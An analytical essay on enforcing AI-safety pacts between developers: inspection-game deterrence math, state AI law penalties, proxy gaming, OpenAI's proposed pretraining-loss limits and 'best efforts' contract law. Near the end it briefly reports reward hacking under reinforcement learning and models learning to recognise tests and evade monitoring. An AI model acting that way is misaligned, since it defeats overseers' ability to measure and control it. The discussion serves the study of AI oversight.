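In a pact, a company that confesses to a violation pays more than it would after any other report, so confessions don't need checking. The reward for a clean inspection could be the return of part of a deposit, which would also give companies less reason to resent inspectors.

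### The deterrence condition

Let G be what North gains by cheating, P the penalty, d the chance that an inspection finds a real breach, and x the chance of an inspection. Assume that North cares only about average results and keeps its gain even if it is caught. Cheating then brings G − xdP, and honesty brings nothing extra, so honesty is at least as good when

x ≥ G / (dP).

With a gain of 50, a penalty of 200 and a 0.8 chance of finding a breach, x must be at least 50/160, or 0.3125. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they accuse an honest company with probability f, honesty costs xfP on average, and the condition becomes

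x ≥ G / ((d − f)P).

A false-alarm rate of 5% raises the minimum to 50/150, or one third. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for lawsuits, except that the chance of a penalty now depends on how often someone inspects as well as on how good the evidence is.

A lower penalty requires more frequent inspection. The table keeps the same gain and error rates and assumes that one inspection costs 8.

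| Penalty | Minimum chance of inspection | Average cost of inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| 200 | 33.3% | 2.67 |
| 100 | 66.7% | 5.33 |
| 67 | 100% | 8 |
| 50 | No rate is enough | None |

If something caps the penalty below about 67, North gains by cheating even when an inspector comes every time. Better inspections can help a little, and a perfect one would lower the minimum penalty to 50.

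In the same example, a fine of 60 for confessing would encourage a company that has cheated to come forward, because at a 40% inspection rate it expects to lose 64 by keeping quiet. The fine would still exceed the 50 it gained by cheating.

All of this works only if North believes the stated rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) makes the general point that people respond to the audit rate they expect, which may be lower than the true rate if the inspector keeps that rate hidden. A pact should therefore publish its rate and hide only the inspection dates.

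A fixed number of visits creates a different problem, because the inspected side can tell when they have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game, devised by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over many periods and the other side can count them. If a pact allowed four visits a year and North had received all four by September, it could break the pact until January without risking a visit. Deciding by a separate random draw each month whether to inspect would avoid this. So would requiring North to keep logs, because an inspector who came in February could still find what happened in October.

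### Why would the inspector bother?

Suppose the deterrent works and North stays honest. Every inspection then costs 8 and finds nothing, so the inspector would like to stop. If the inspector stops, North will cheat. If North always cheats, the inspector will always inspect, and North will go back to being honest. Neither side can settle on a fixed course, so each acts unpredictably.

Game theorists can work out the rates. Let y be the chance that North cheats and v the value of a catch to the inspector. Inspecting brings ydv − c on average, where c is its cost. The inspector is indifferent when

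y = c / (dv).

If a catch is worth 100 to the inspector, North cheats with probability 8/(0.8 × 100), or 10%. North is indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspection rate is one third, as before, so the inspector visits at that rate. An inspector who could commit to a rate slightly above one third would visit almost as often and face no cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* calls this power to commit "inspector leadership". *Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking who opens its patients' records, likewise has the hospital announce its policy first because it does better that way.

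The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for y. If the penalty doubles to 400, the inspector visits half as often and North still cheats 10% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection theory to the oversight of AI systems, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, as predicted, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts. So larger penalties probably do some good even without commitment.

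The paradox also depends on who collects the fine. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models an inspector who collects the fine and avoids the loss from the crime when they catch an offender. With a fine of 200 and a loss of 50, a catch is worth 250 to the inspector, and cheating falls to 4%. Doubling the fine then cuts cheating to about 2%. But an inspector who keeps the fines has a strong reason to report breaches that never happened.

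Debt has the same weakness. *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* notes that debt minimizes the cost of monitoring but isn't efficient after the fact. Once a borrower has defaulted, the lender knows that the contract made lying unprofitable and would rather not pay to check.

A pact could commit its inspector in several ways. The members could pay for a year of inspections in advance, so that skipping one would save no money. A public lottery could choose the dates, like the urn that Townsend imagined both parties watching. Or the members could hire an outsider who earns a fee for each inspection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* warns that a separately paid supervisor can restore commitment but may collude with the company it watches.

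These arrangements ensure that an auditor turns up, but it is harder to ensure that the auditor inspects carefully. If an inattentive auditor finds real breaches only 30% of the time, the minimum penalty needed to deter a breach that gains 50 rises from 67 to 200, even with an inspection every year.

### Why not just threaten something enormous?

In theory, the cheapest policy is a very large penalty with almost no inspection. Townsend saw that if the penalty could be severe enough, the inspection rate could fall almost to zero, but not to zero itself, because a penalty doesn't deter anyone who is never inspected. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues find the same problem with rewards. A buyer who checks work at random can always save a little more by promising a larger payment and checking less often, so their model has no best contract unless payments are limited or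 the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate.

False alarms are one reason not to combine very large penalties with very rare inspections. At a penalty of 200 and an inspection rate of one third, an honest North has a 1 in 60 chance each year of wrongly losing 200. At a penalty of 20,000 and a rate of 1 in 300, it has a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly losing 20,000. The average loss is about 3.3 a year in both cases, but a company that couldn't survive the larger penalty would be foolish to sign the second pact. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* finds that only a firm that bears none of the harm of false accusations would raise penalties without limit.

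Companies can also lose only what they have, so a developer that has spent its investors' money on chips may be unable to pay even a fair penalty. The pact can then use rewards instead, paid from a fund that members filled when they joined. Garbuz and colleagues give an example of how much random checking matters here. Good work costs a contractor 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, and an inspection costs 1. If the buyer checks every time, inspection uses up the whole gain. If the buyer checks one time in ten and pays 10 when it finds good work, the contractor still receives 1 on average and the buyer keeps 0.9.

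Courts also limit the size of the penalty. American judges generally enforce a sum agreed for breach only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, and they refuse to enforce one meant to punish. Random inspection can require a penalty larger than the harm, because some breaches go undetected. In the earlier example, each company promised to spend 5 on safety, and when North dropped to 2, it gained 4.5 and South lost 9. At an inspection rate of one third, the penalty has to be 18, twice South's loss. If a court allowed only 9, the inspection rate would have to rise to two thirds. Judges do give the parties more room when the harm is hard to measure, which helps safety pacts. A deposit that each company forfeits after a breach would be easier to collect, though a court may treat an excessive forfeit as a penalty too.

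Deterrence depends on what a developer gains by cheating, so a modest fine can be enough to prevent an accident whose harm would exceed any fine, provided that cutting the corner saves little. The penalty has to follow from the missed test or the unguarded model, before anything goes wrong, because a catastrophe may bankrupt the company and a penalty afterward would come too late to help anyone. Any cheating that the penalty doesn't deter also matters more when the potential harm is this large. A 10% rate of violations might be tolerable for paperwork deadlines, but it would be alarming for tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

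*Audit Games* adds that punishment harms the punisher too. For example, a hospital that fines its staff heavily becomes an unpleasant place to work. Similarly, a government that relies on a developer's models may hesitate to impose a penalty that would cripple the developer.

### What the current rules threaten

Three states have gone further than the White House Accord, which asks its signatories to hire outside auditors but attaches no penalty to what they find. In the formula, P is zero for the Accord, so no amount of auditing deters anything unless the findings have consequences elsewhere.

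| State law | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, already in force | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with registration from 2027 and audits from 2028 | Every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

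The amounts come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. California and Illinois define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. In all three states only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so a rival that discovers a breach can only report it.

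Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's law were tougher. SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and a California Assembly committee reports that an earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030. An older text of New York's law, in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as court orders to stop the conduct. The current section on violations provides only for fines.

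Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied", and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

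The annual duty partly solves the commitment problem, because the auditor has to come whether or not anyone expects to find a breach. It does less to ensure that the auditor searches thoroughly. A flat fee removes the temptation to invent breaches, but it also gives the auditor no financial reward for finding real ones. And since the developer chooses the next year's auditor, an auditor who finds too much could lose the work.

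The fines look small beside what a company might gain. Suppose that skipping a promised test lets a developer release a model a week early, and that the model adds 10% to that week's revenue. The smallest company the laws cover, with revenue of $500 million a year, would gain about $1 million. Even if an audit is certain, a $1 million fine deters only gains below $750,000 at the error rates used above, so this company would still gain slightly by cheating. A company with a hundred times the revenue would gain about $96 million, and deterring it would take a penalty of at least $128 million.

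The older maximum of $10 million would have deterred the small company but not the large one. The result also depends on whether a court counts a 30-day breach as one violation or 30, which the penalty sections don't specify. Under the Illinois and New York limits, 30 violations could cost $88 million, which is closer to a real deterrent but still less than $128 million. Audits aren't guaranteed in California and New York, so the state has to rely on incident reports, published documents and employees who speak up. SB 53 protects some of those employees and lets a court award legal fees to one who wins a retaliation suit.

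### What else could deter a large company?

For the larger company, the other consequences of a finding would have to cost about $127 million. The most direct would be an order to withdraw the model, which the older New York text might have allowed. An advantage of such an order is that its cost to the company grows with the offense, because the company loses whatever future revenue the early release would have earned. A fine set as a multiple of the gain would also grow with the offense. If the penalty is always four times the gain, as in the example with 50 and 200, an inspection rate of one third is enough for companies of any size, though the regulator then has to prove how large the gain was.

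Victims may also sue. The Illinois law gives them no new right to do so, but it leaves other remedies in place, and a published audit report would give them some initial evidence. Redactions limit the report's usefulness, because a developer may remove trade secrets and security details, and even the state can see only the redacted version.

Customers can act on less evidence than a court needs, because they only have to notice that an audit report is missing or bad, not prove a breach. A government department or a bank could refuse to buy models from any developer without a clean report, and losing one such customer could easily cost the developer more than $3 million. Rivals could also respond by ending the pact after a finding. If the pact saves North 4.5 a year, an auditor with the error rates above would then deter a one-year gain of 4.5, as long as the pact would otherwise have lasted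 at least another 16 months or so.

All of these depend on people hearing about the breach, so the published report may deter more than the fine does. The fine may serve mainly to make companies hire an auditor, and it is weak even for that purpose. A thorough audit of a frontier developer could well cost more than $1 million, the most Illinois can charge for a first failure to have one. A company might save money by paying the fine, but people would see that it had no report and wonder why. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so at least two of the companies likely to face these audits seem to expect they can tolerate them.

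## What goes wrong when obligations follow what can be measured?

Suppose the inspections work perfectly, and every year an auditor confirms that North has spent 20% of its compute on approved safety projects. North's models may still be no safer than before. A pact that counts chip-hours gives North's managers a reason to pick projects that use many chips. Reading through a model's strange answers by hand takes almost no compute, so North may stop doing it and still pass the audit, even if that work used to reveal the worst problems.

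### One measure for several tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A principal, such as an employer, benefits from an agent's effort on several tasks but sees a noisy signal of effort on some and no signal on others. Effort burdens the agent, and effort on one task can make effort on another more burdensome, as when both use the same hours. The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to each signal. The agent dislikes risk, so the principal has to pay extra when a bonus depends on a noisy signal.

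With two tasks, of which only the first leaves a signal, the best bonus on the first is

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes costlier as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures the increase in the cost of one task when the agent does more of the other. σ² is the noise in the signal, and r is the agent's dislike of risk. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work.

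Suppose each extra unit of the measured task displaces half a unit of the unmeasured task, and an extra unit of either is worth 1. Even if the signal has no noise, the best bonus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per unit, half of what the measured task is worth. If an extra unit of the unmeasured task is worth 2, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth more than 2, the principal should charge the agent for doing the measured task. Measuring that task better won't change this, because the loss comes from displaced work on the unmeasured task.

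Holmström and Milgrom also considered agents who, like most people, do some work without a bonus, and who care only about their total hours. If the result is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a flat wage, because any bonus would draw all of the agent's hours to the measured task. They applied the argument to teachers, who may neglect to teach creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

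This gives contract theorists a reason why parties may leave out a term that a court could easily enforce: enforcing it would damage something else they value. If North's researchers already look for flaws in their models because the flaws worry them, a heavy fine tied to chip-hours could do more harm than a bare promise to do safety work.

### How strong should the reward be?

In papers from 1992 and 2002, George Baker asked how strongly to reward someone when the only available measure responds to the wrong things. Let a be North's real safety work and g its gaming of the measure, such as running wasteful experiments to use up chip-hours. The true value is a, but the proxy is a + 2g, so it rises twice as fast with gaming as with real work. North's costs are (a² + g²)/2, and it receives b for each unit of the proxy.

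North chooses a and g to maximize b(a + 2g) − (a² + g²)/2, which gives a = b and g = 2b. The payment moves money from one party to the other, so it cancels out of the total. The total gain is the true value minus North's costs:

b − (b² + 4b²)/2 = b − 2.5b².

The gain is largest when b is one fifth.

| Strength of the reward | Real work | Gaming | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
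| 0.2, the best | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1, full strength | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 1, paid on true value instead | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the reward at full strength, North does exactly as much real work as it should, but it also spends 2 on gaming, which leaves the parties 1.5 worse off than with no reward. Any reward strength above 0.4 is worse than no reward. Changing the proxy's units wouldn't help, because the parties would adjust b to match. How much the best contract can recover depends on the angle between the direction in which North's actions push the proxy and the direction in which they push the true value. Here that angle is about 63 degrees, and the best contract recovers a share of the possible 0.5 equal to the square of the angle's cosine, which is one fifth.

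A proxy's past accuracy offers little protection against gaming once a contract rewards it. Before anyone rewarded this proxy, North had no reason to game it, so it rose one for one with real safety work. A statistician would have found a perfect correlation and might have recommended the proxy for the contract.

### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss, too, has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. To calculate it, a developer shows the model text it hasn't trained on, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and averages −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing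 among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers base shared safety standards on them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict text. He accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

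He therefore proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes down. He didn't fix the first limit or say who would decide whether a company had crossed it. Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI staff soon explained that they weren't making a specific proposal.

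### A measure that began to move quickly

In METR's analysis two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A developer with a loss of 0.76 would have needed almost three years to reach 0.70 at the old pace, but would need less than five months at the new one. If negotiators chose a limit in January, every company could reach it by summer.

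The cause of the acceleration is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of saved-up research at once, in which case the fast pace may not last. METR's data came from 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of text was small. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Toby Ord, who studies AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. The post describes this as doubtful but possible.

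Developers also measure loss in different ways. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and one company divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first model's loss is 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. The second model has the same total, so its loss per token is 910/1,300 = 0.70. If a pact forbade loss below 0.75, only the second company would breach it, though neither model predicts the text better. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily build a shared test set for all frontier developers (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group).

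### What loss leaves out

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit, summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. A company can also change its loss figure by changing how it trains or how it formats the test. And a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

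The evidence for the first reason comes from OpenAI's own models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has its own version. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that Kaplan gave. The last column adds scores from the public index, listed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version | Score on Epoch's index |
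|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on the release |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. The gap is slightly smaller on the public index, but the conclusion is the same. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

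According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. A limit on capability needs an upper bound. If an auditor measures a very low loss, a panel can be fairly sure that the model is capable. But a model that complies by keeping its loss above the limit could still be capable of almost anything that reinforcement learning can teach, so a certificate of compliance would reassure rivals very little.

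Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a loss limit would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their index scores to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The leading open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) didn't depend on lower loss. A limit on loss would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain. He also got similar results when he measured loss separately on code, web text and other data, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's use of code distorts its curve.

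Ivanov's estimate may be too low for a world with a limit, because developers in his sample were free to improve pretraining and had less reason to look for gains elsewhere. In the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained about 18 points on the public index with hardly any change in loss. That is roughly 20 points a year, almost three times Ivanov's figure, but part of the gain came from inventing reasoning models, which OpenAI could do only once.

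### How a cap differs from a reward

Holmström, Milgrom and Baker wrote mainly about rewards, but Pachocki proposed a cap, which distorts behavior in the opposite direction. A company rewarded on a proxy does too much of the measured activity and tries to look better than it is, while a company under a cap moves to activities the cap doesn't cover and tries to make its model look worse than it is. If a pact rewarded low loss, an auditor would check whether the training data contained the test text. If it limited how low the loss could go, the auditor would have to look for abilities the company had hidden, which is usually harder.

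A cap also has no effect until a company gets close to it. A reward for safety spending affects every chip-hour, whereas a developer at 0.80 can ignore a limit of 0.70 for now. It may even hurry to reach 0.70 before its rivals, since it gains nothing by stopping short.

Shifting to other activities can undo a cap even if nobody cheats. Let x be a developer's progress in pretraining and y its progress in reinforcement learning, each adding equally to what its models can do. The developer's benefit is x + y, and its cost is (x² + y²)/2 + xy/2. The xy/2 term is there because both kinds of work need the same chips and researchers.

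Without a limit, the developer chooses x = y = 2/3. Suppose a pact caps pretraining progress, x, at 1/3. This frees chips and people for reinforcement learning, so the developer raises reinforcement learning progress, y, to 5/6. Pretraining progress falls by 1/3, and reinforcement learning progress rises by 1/6. If both kinds of progress are equally dangerous, the cap still reduces the total danger. If reinforcement learning is twice as dangerous for the same gain in ability, the total danger is unchanged. If it is more than twice as dangerous, the pact increases the total danger.

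Kaplan's worry that more reinforcement learning makes a model more dangerous is reasonable, because this training rewards whatever gets a high score, which can include tricks that the developer never intended. He also thinks a cap would lead companies to build smaller pretrained models and train them more afterwards. But nobody has measured the ratio that the example depends on, and he describes the evidence in his post as preliminary and circumstantial.

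The example also assumes that a developer can make progress in reinforcement learning without better pretraining. If new techniques work well only on a model with a lower loss, the cap would slow that progress too, and the developer would recover less of what it lost to the cap. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build still smarter systems under the cap. OpenAI's history gives this view some support, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

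### Gaming, unused methods and the missing judge

A company could also raise its measured loss deliberately. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token that contains a Z, and since −log 0 is infinite, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, yet it would comply with any limit on how low the loss may be.

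Any auditor would notice this trick, but a subtler version could pass. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or add data that worsens the loss on the test set but barely affects anything else. It could have an innocent reason to do either, so even an honest auditor might not know whether to call it gaming. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to give the model a short extra training run that tries to bring out hidden abilities. These outside auditors would need deep access and considerable skill.

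The AI Futures analysis raises a problem that accurate measurement wouldn't solve. Companies under a cap would keep discovering better training methods and would have reason to store them, building up a stock of unused progress known as an overhang. If someone leaks or steals the methods, other developers can use them at once. A company that leaves the pact can also use its own stored methods to catch up quickly with where it would have been without the cap.

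An overhang also makes cheating more tempting the longer the pact lasts. In the earlier inspection example, a gain of 50 from cheating and a penalty of 200 required an inspection rate of one third. If the stored methods double the gain to 100, the required rate rises to two thirds. A pact that deters cheating in its first month may not deter it in its twelfth unless the members raise the penalty or inspect more often.

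Someone would also have to rule on these questions, and Pachocki's post doesn't say who. Larsen and colleagues support the limit only if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. Without a third party, each company would decide for itself whether its new tokenizer was a trick or an improvement, much as xAI decided that its honesty rule didn't cover a coding model.

### What the theorists would change

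Adding a second measure helps if gaming affects it differently from the first. In Baker's example, suppose the parties find a second proxy, a + g, which responds to gaming half as strongly as the original, a + 2g. A contract that pays 2 for each unit of the new proxy and charges 1 for each unit of the old one pays 2(a + g) − (a + 2g) = a, so the gaming cancels and the parties get the full 0.5. This works only if they know exactly how each proxy responds to gaming, and noise in either measure makes the contract less attractive.

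The simplest way to combine several measures into a cap is to stop a developer when any one of them crosses its limit. Limits of 0.89 on loss and 145 on the capability index would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. But this rule produces more false alarms. If each of three measures wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so about 14% of the time.

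Kaplan proposes such a combination: a score for the finished model's general abilities, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures for unreleased models. Each measure has a weakness. A company under a cap would want its model to get a low general abilities score. Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them, which would make the monitoring tests less reliable. The research speed-up may matter most, but even the company has trouble measuring it.

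Multitask theory also implies that incentives on a bad proxy should be weak, which conflicts with the earlier finding that a weak penalty may deter nobody. A pact can avoid the conflict by setting different penalties for different acts. A model that crosses a loss limit could trigger an examination and a delay before the next training run, but no fine. This would burden the company, but not enough to justify elaborate tricks. A company that hides a training run or falsifies its test results could face the heaviest penalty the pact allows. Honest companies rarely do either by accident, so a strong penalty for these acts distorts little useful work.

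Audits for gaming allow stronger incentives. If audits catch enough tricks that each unit of gaming raises the proxy by 0.5 instead of 2, the best incentive strength in Baker's example rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the gain from 0.1 to 0.4. The members should therefore set up the audits first and increase the penalties as they learn how many tricks the auditors catch.

Another remedy is to limit the unmeasured activity. Holmström and Milgrom argued that an employer who can't measure an employee's main work well should restrict what the employee does on the side. In a pact, that could mean a cap on the compute a company uses for reinforcement learning, which could be checked in job logs. But Kaplan notes that developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to be honest and harmless. A cap on all reinforcement learning would therefore limit safety training too, while exempting safety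 training would give companies a reason to relabel other training as safety training.

Larsen and colleagues would be "much more in favor" of the loss limit if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, because that would reduce the overhang. But rivals would then have to verify what researchers are working on, and a new method is among the hardest things to prove. Faisal describes a narrower proposal from Amodei, under which a company wouldn't use a new frontier-advancing model for AI research until a fixed number of days after training it. An auditor could check the dates and usage logs without measuring the model's capabilities, although someone would still have to define "frontier-advancing". Faisal also reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of similar concerns. An evaluator inside the company could easily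 confirm such a delay.

### Is an imperfect limit still worth having?

The disagreement about Pachocki's idea is mostly over whether a flawed limit would lead to a better one. Larsen and colleagues think it would, because they expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and the members to amend the standard. They think the gap around reinforcement learning makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that a working agreement on loss would make it easier to add limits on other kinds of progress. They concede that the agreement might take the place of a better rule, but think this less likely. Almost every way of slowing AI development creates an overhang, and they think the overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

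Loss also has an advantage over compute, the most familiar alternative. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a better basis for pacing than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, whereas a loss limit would apply however few chips a company had used. The blog adds that rivals don't need comparable figures at first, because the trend within each company's own models is informative. A pact could start by requiring every member to publish that trend.

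Zach Stein-Perlman disagrees in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He thinks a company could easily raise its loss while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. He also thinks limiting the models a company may create is the wrong approach, because research continues while the limit is in place. He would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, or make them wait before deploying new models. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agrees that a rule about pretraining alone is not enough. He would stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

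Kaplan's third objection is the most serious for supporters of a limit, because it implies that the rule could increase the danger even if every member complied. The objection would be much weaker if the pact also measured what reinforcement learning adds to each model. A developer could report its model's index score before and after that stage, and an auditor could rerun both tests. If the gain from reinforcement learning jumped soon after the limit took effect, the members would know that effort had moved there and could revise the limit before the next round of models.

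## What does a promise of best efforts or reasonable safeguards bind anyone to?

If a pact names a quantity in advance, such as chip-hours or pretraining loss, companies can game it. For promises that are hard to measure, lawyers have long used a standard of conduct instead, such as "best efforts" or "reasonable safeguards", and left a court to decide afterwards what it required.

Contract theorists tend to predict that parties will avoid "best efforts" and "reasonable" clauses, because effort is their standard example of something a court can't verify. But these clauses are common. In a library of 24,965 contracts, Scott and Triantis (2006, *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*) found "best efforts" terms in 17% and "reasonable" terms in 53%.

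### A brewer that stopped trying

In 1972 Falstaff Brewing bought the brands and distribution system of Ballantine, a loss-making brewer in Newark. It paid $4 million plus 50 cents for each barrel of Ballantine beer it sold over the next six years, and promised to use its best efforts "to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". Falstaff lost money on the beer. In 1975 a new controlling investor, Paul Kalmanovitz, cut Ballantine's yearly advertising from $1 million to $115,000 and closed four of Falstaff's six retail distribution centers. By 1976 Ballantine's sales were 46% below their 1974 level, while sales by brewers outside the top fifteen had fallen 13%. Falstaff recovered and earned $8.7 million that year.

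Ballantine's trustee sued and won, and the Second Circuit upheld the result in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979). The court accepted that Falstaff could consider its own interests and didn't have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine. Falstaff could even let sales of its own brands collapse if that raised profits, but it had to give fair consideration to Ballantine's sales volume and had failed to do so.

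The part of the opinion most useful for a safety pact concerns proof. The trustee had to show only that Falstaff didn't care about Ballantine's volume and let it plummet, not which steps Falstaff should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster. The judge could compare Ballantine's sales with other brewers' sales. The judge also had Kalmanovitz's summary of his policy, "We sell beer and you pay for it", and evidence that Falstaff had ignored an offer to distribute Ballantine in New York City and had picked a distributor that owned a competing brand.

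A more specific clause in the contract also required Falstaff to pay $1.1 million for each remaining year if it substantially discontinued distribution. The trustee argued that a 63% fall in sales met that test, but he lost because Falstaff still sold 518,899 barrels in 1977. He could therefore recover for Falstaff's neglect only under the vaguer promise of best efforts.

### How much effort is "best"?

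In 1981, Charles Goetz and Robert Scott argued that courts should read "best efforts" as the level of effort that maximizes the two parties' combined gain. *Putting the "Best" in Best Efforts* (Park 2006) contrasts this with a reading called diligence insurance, under which the promisor need only maximize its own profit from the deal. In the earlier model of safety spending, North alone would choose 2, and the two companies together would choose 5. A promise of best efforts could therefore mean 2 to one judge and 5 to another, and *Bloor* supports something in between.

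Park doubts that judges could find the joint maximum, because if it were easy to find, the parties would have written it into the contract. This objection is especially strong for safety work, because no judge could say what North's testing is worth to South. Park would instead treat the promisor as the other side's agent, with a duty to act for that side's benefit. That is an odd duty to impose on a competitor, since North's managers would have to put South ahead of their own shareholders.

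Some scholars think *Bloor* was wrongly decided. Park reports that Victor Goldberg studied the trial record and concluded that Ballantine was simply leaving the beer business. On his reading, the clause was meant to stop Falstaff from acting opportunistically, and Falstaff had not done so.

Courts also disagree about what these promises require. Miller's *Best Efforts?* describes some courts that refuse to enforce such clauses as too vague, and others that require only the good faith the law already implies in every contract. Many lawyers believe that "best efforts" demands more than "reasonable efforts", but most American jurisdictions, including New York and Delaware, reject that distinction, according to Thau (2021), in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* The drafters of a pact would gain more from negotiating which state's law applies than from negotiating whether to write "best" or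 "reasonable".

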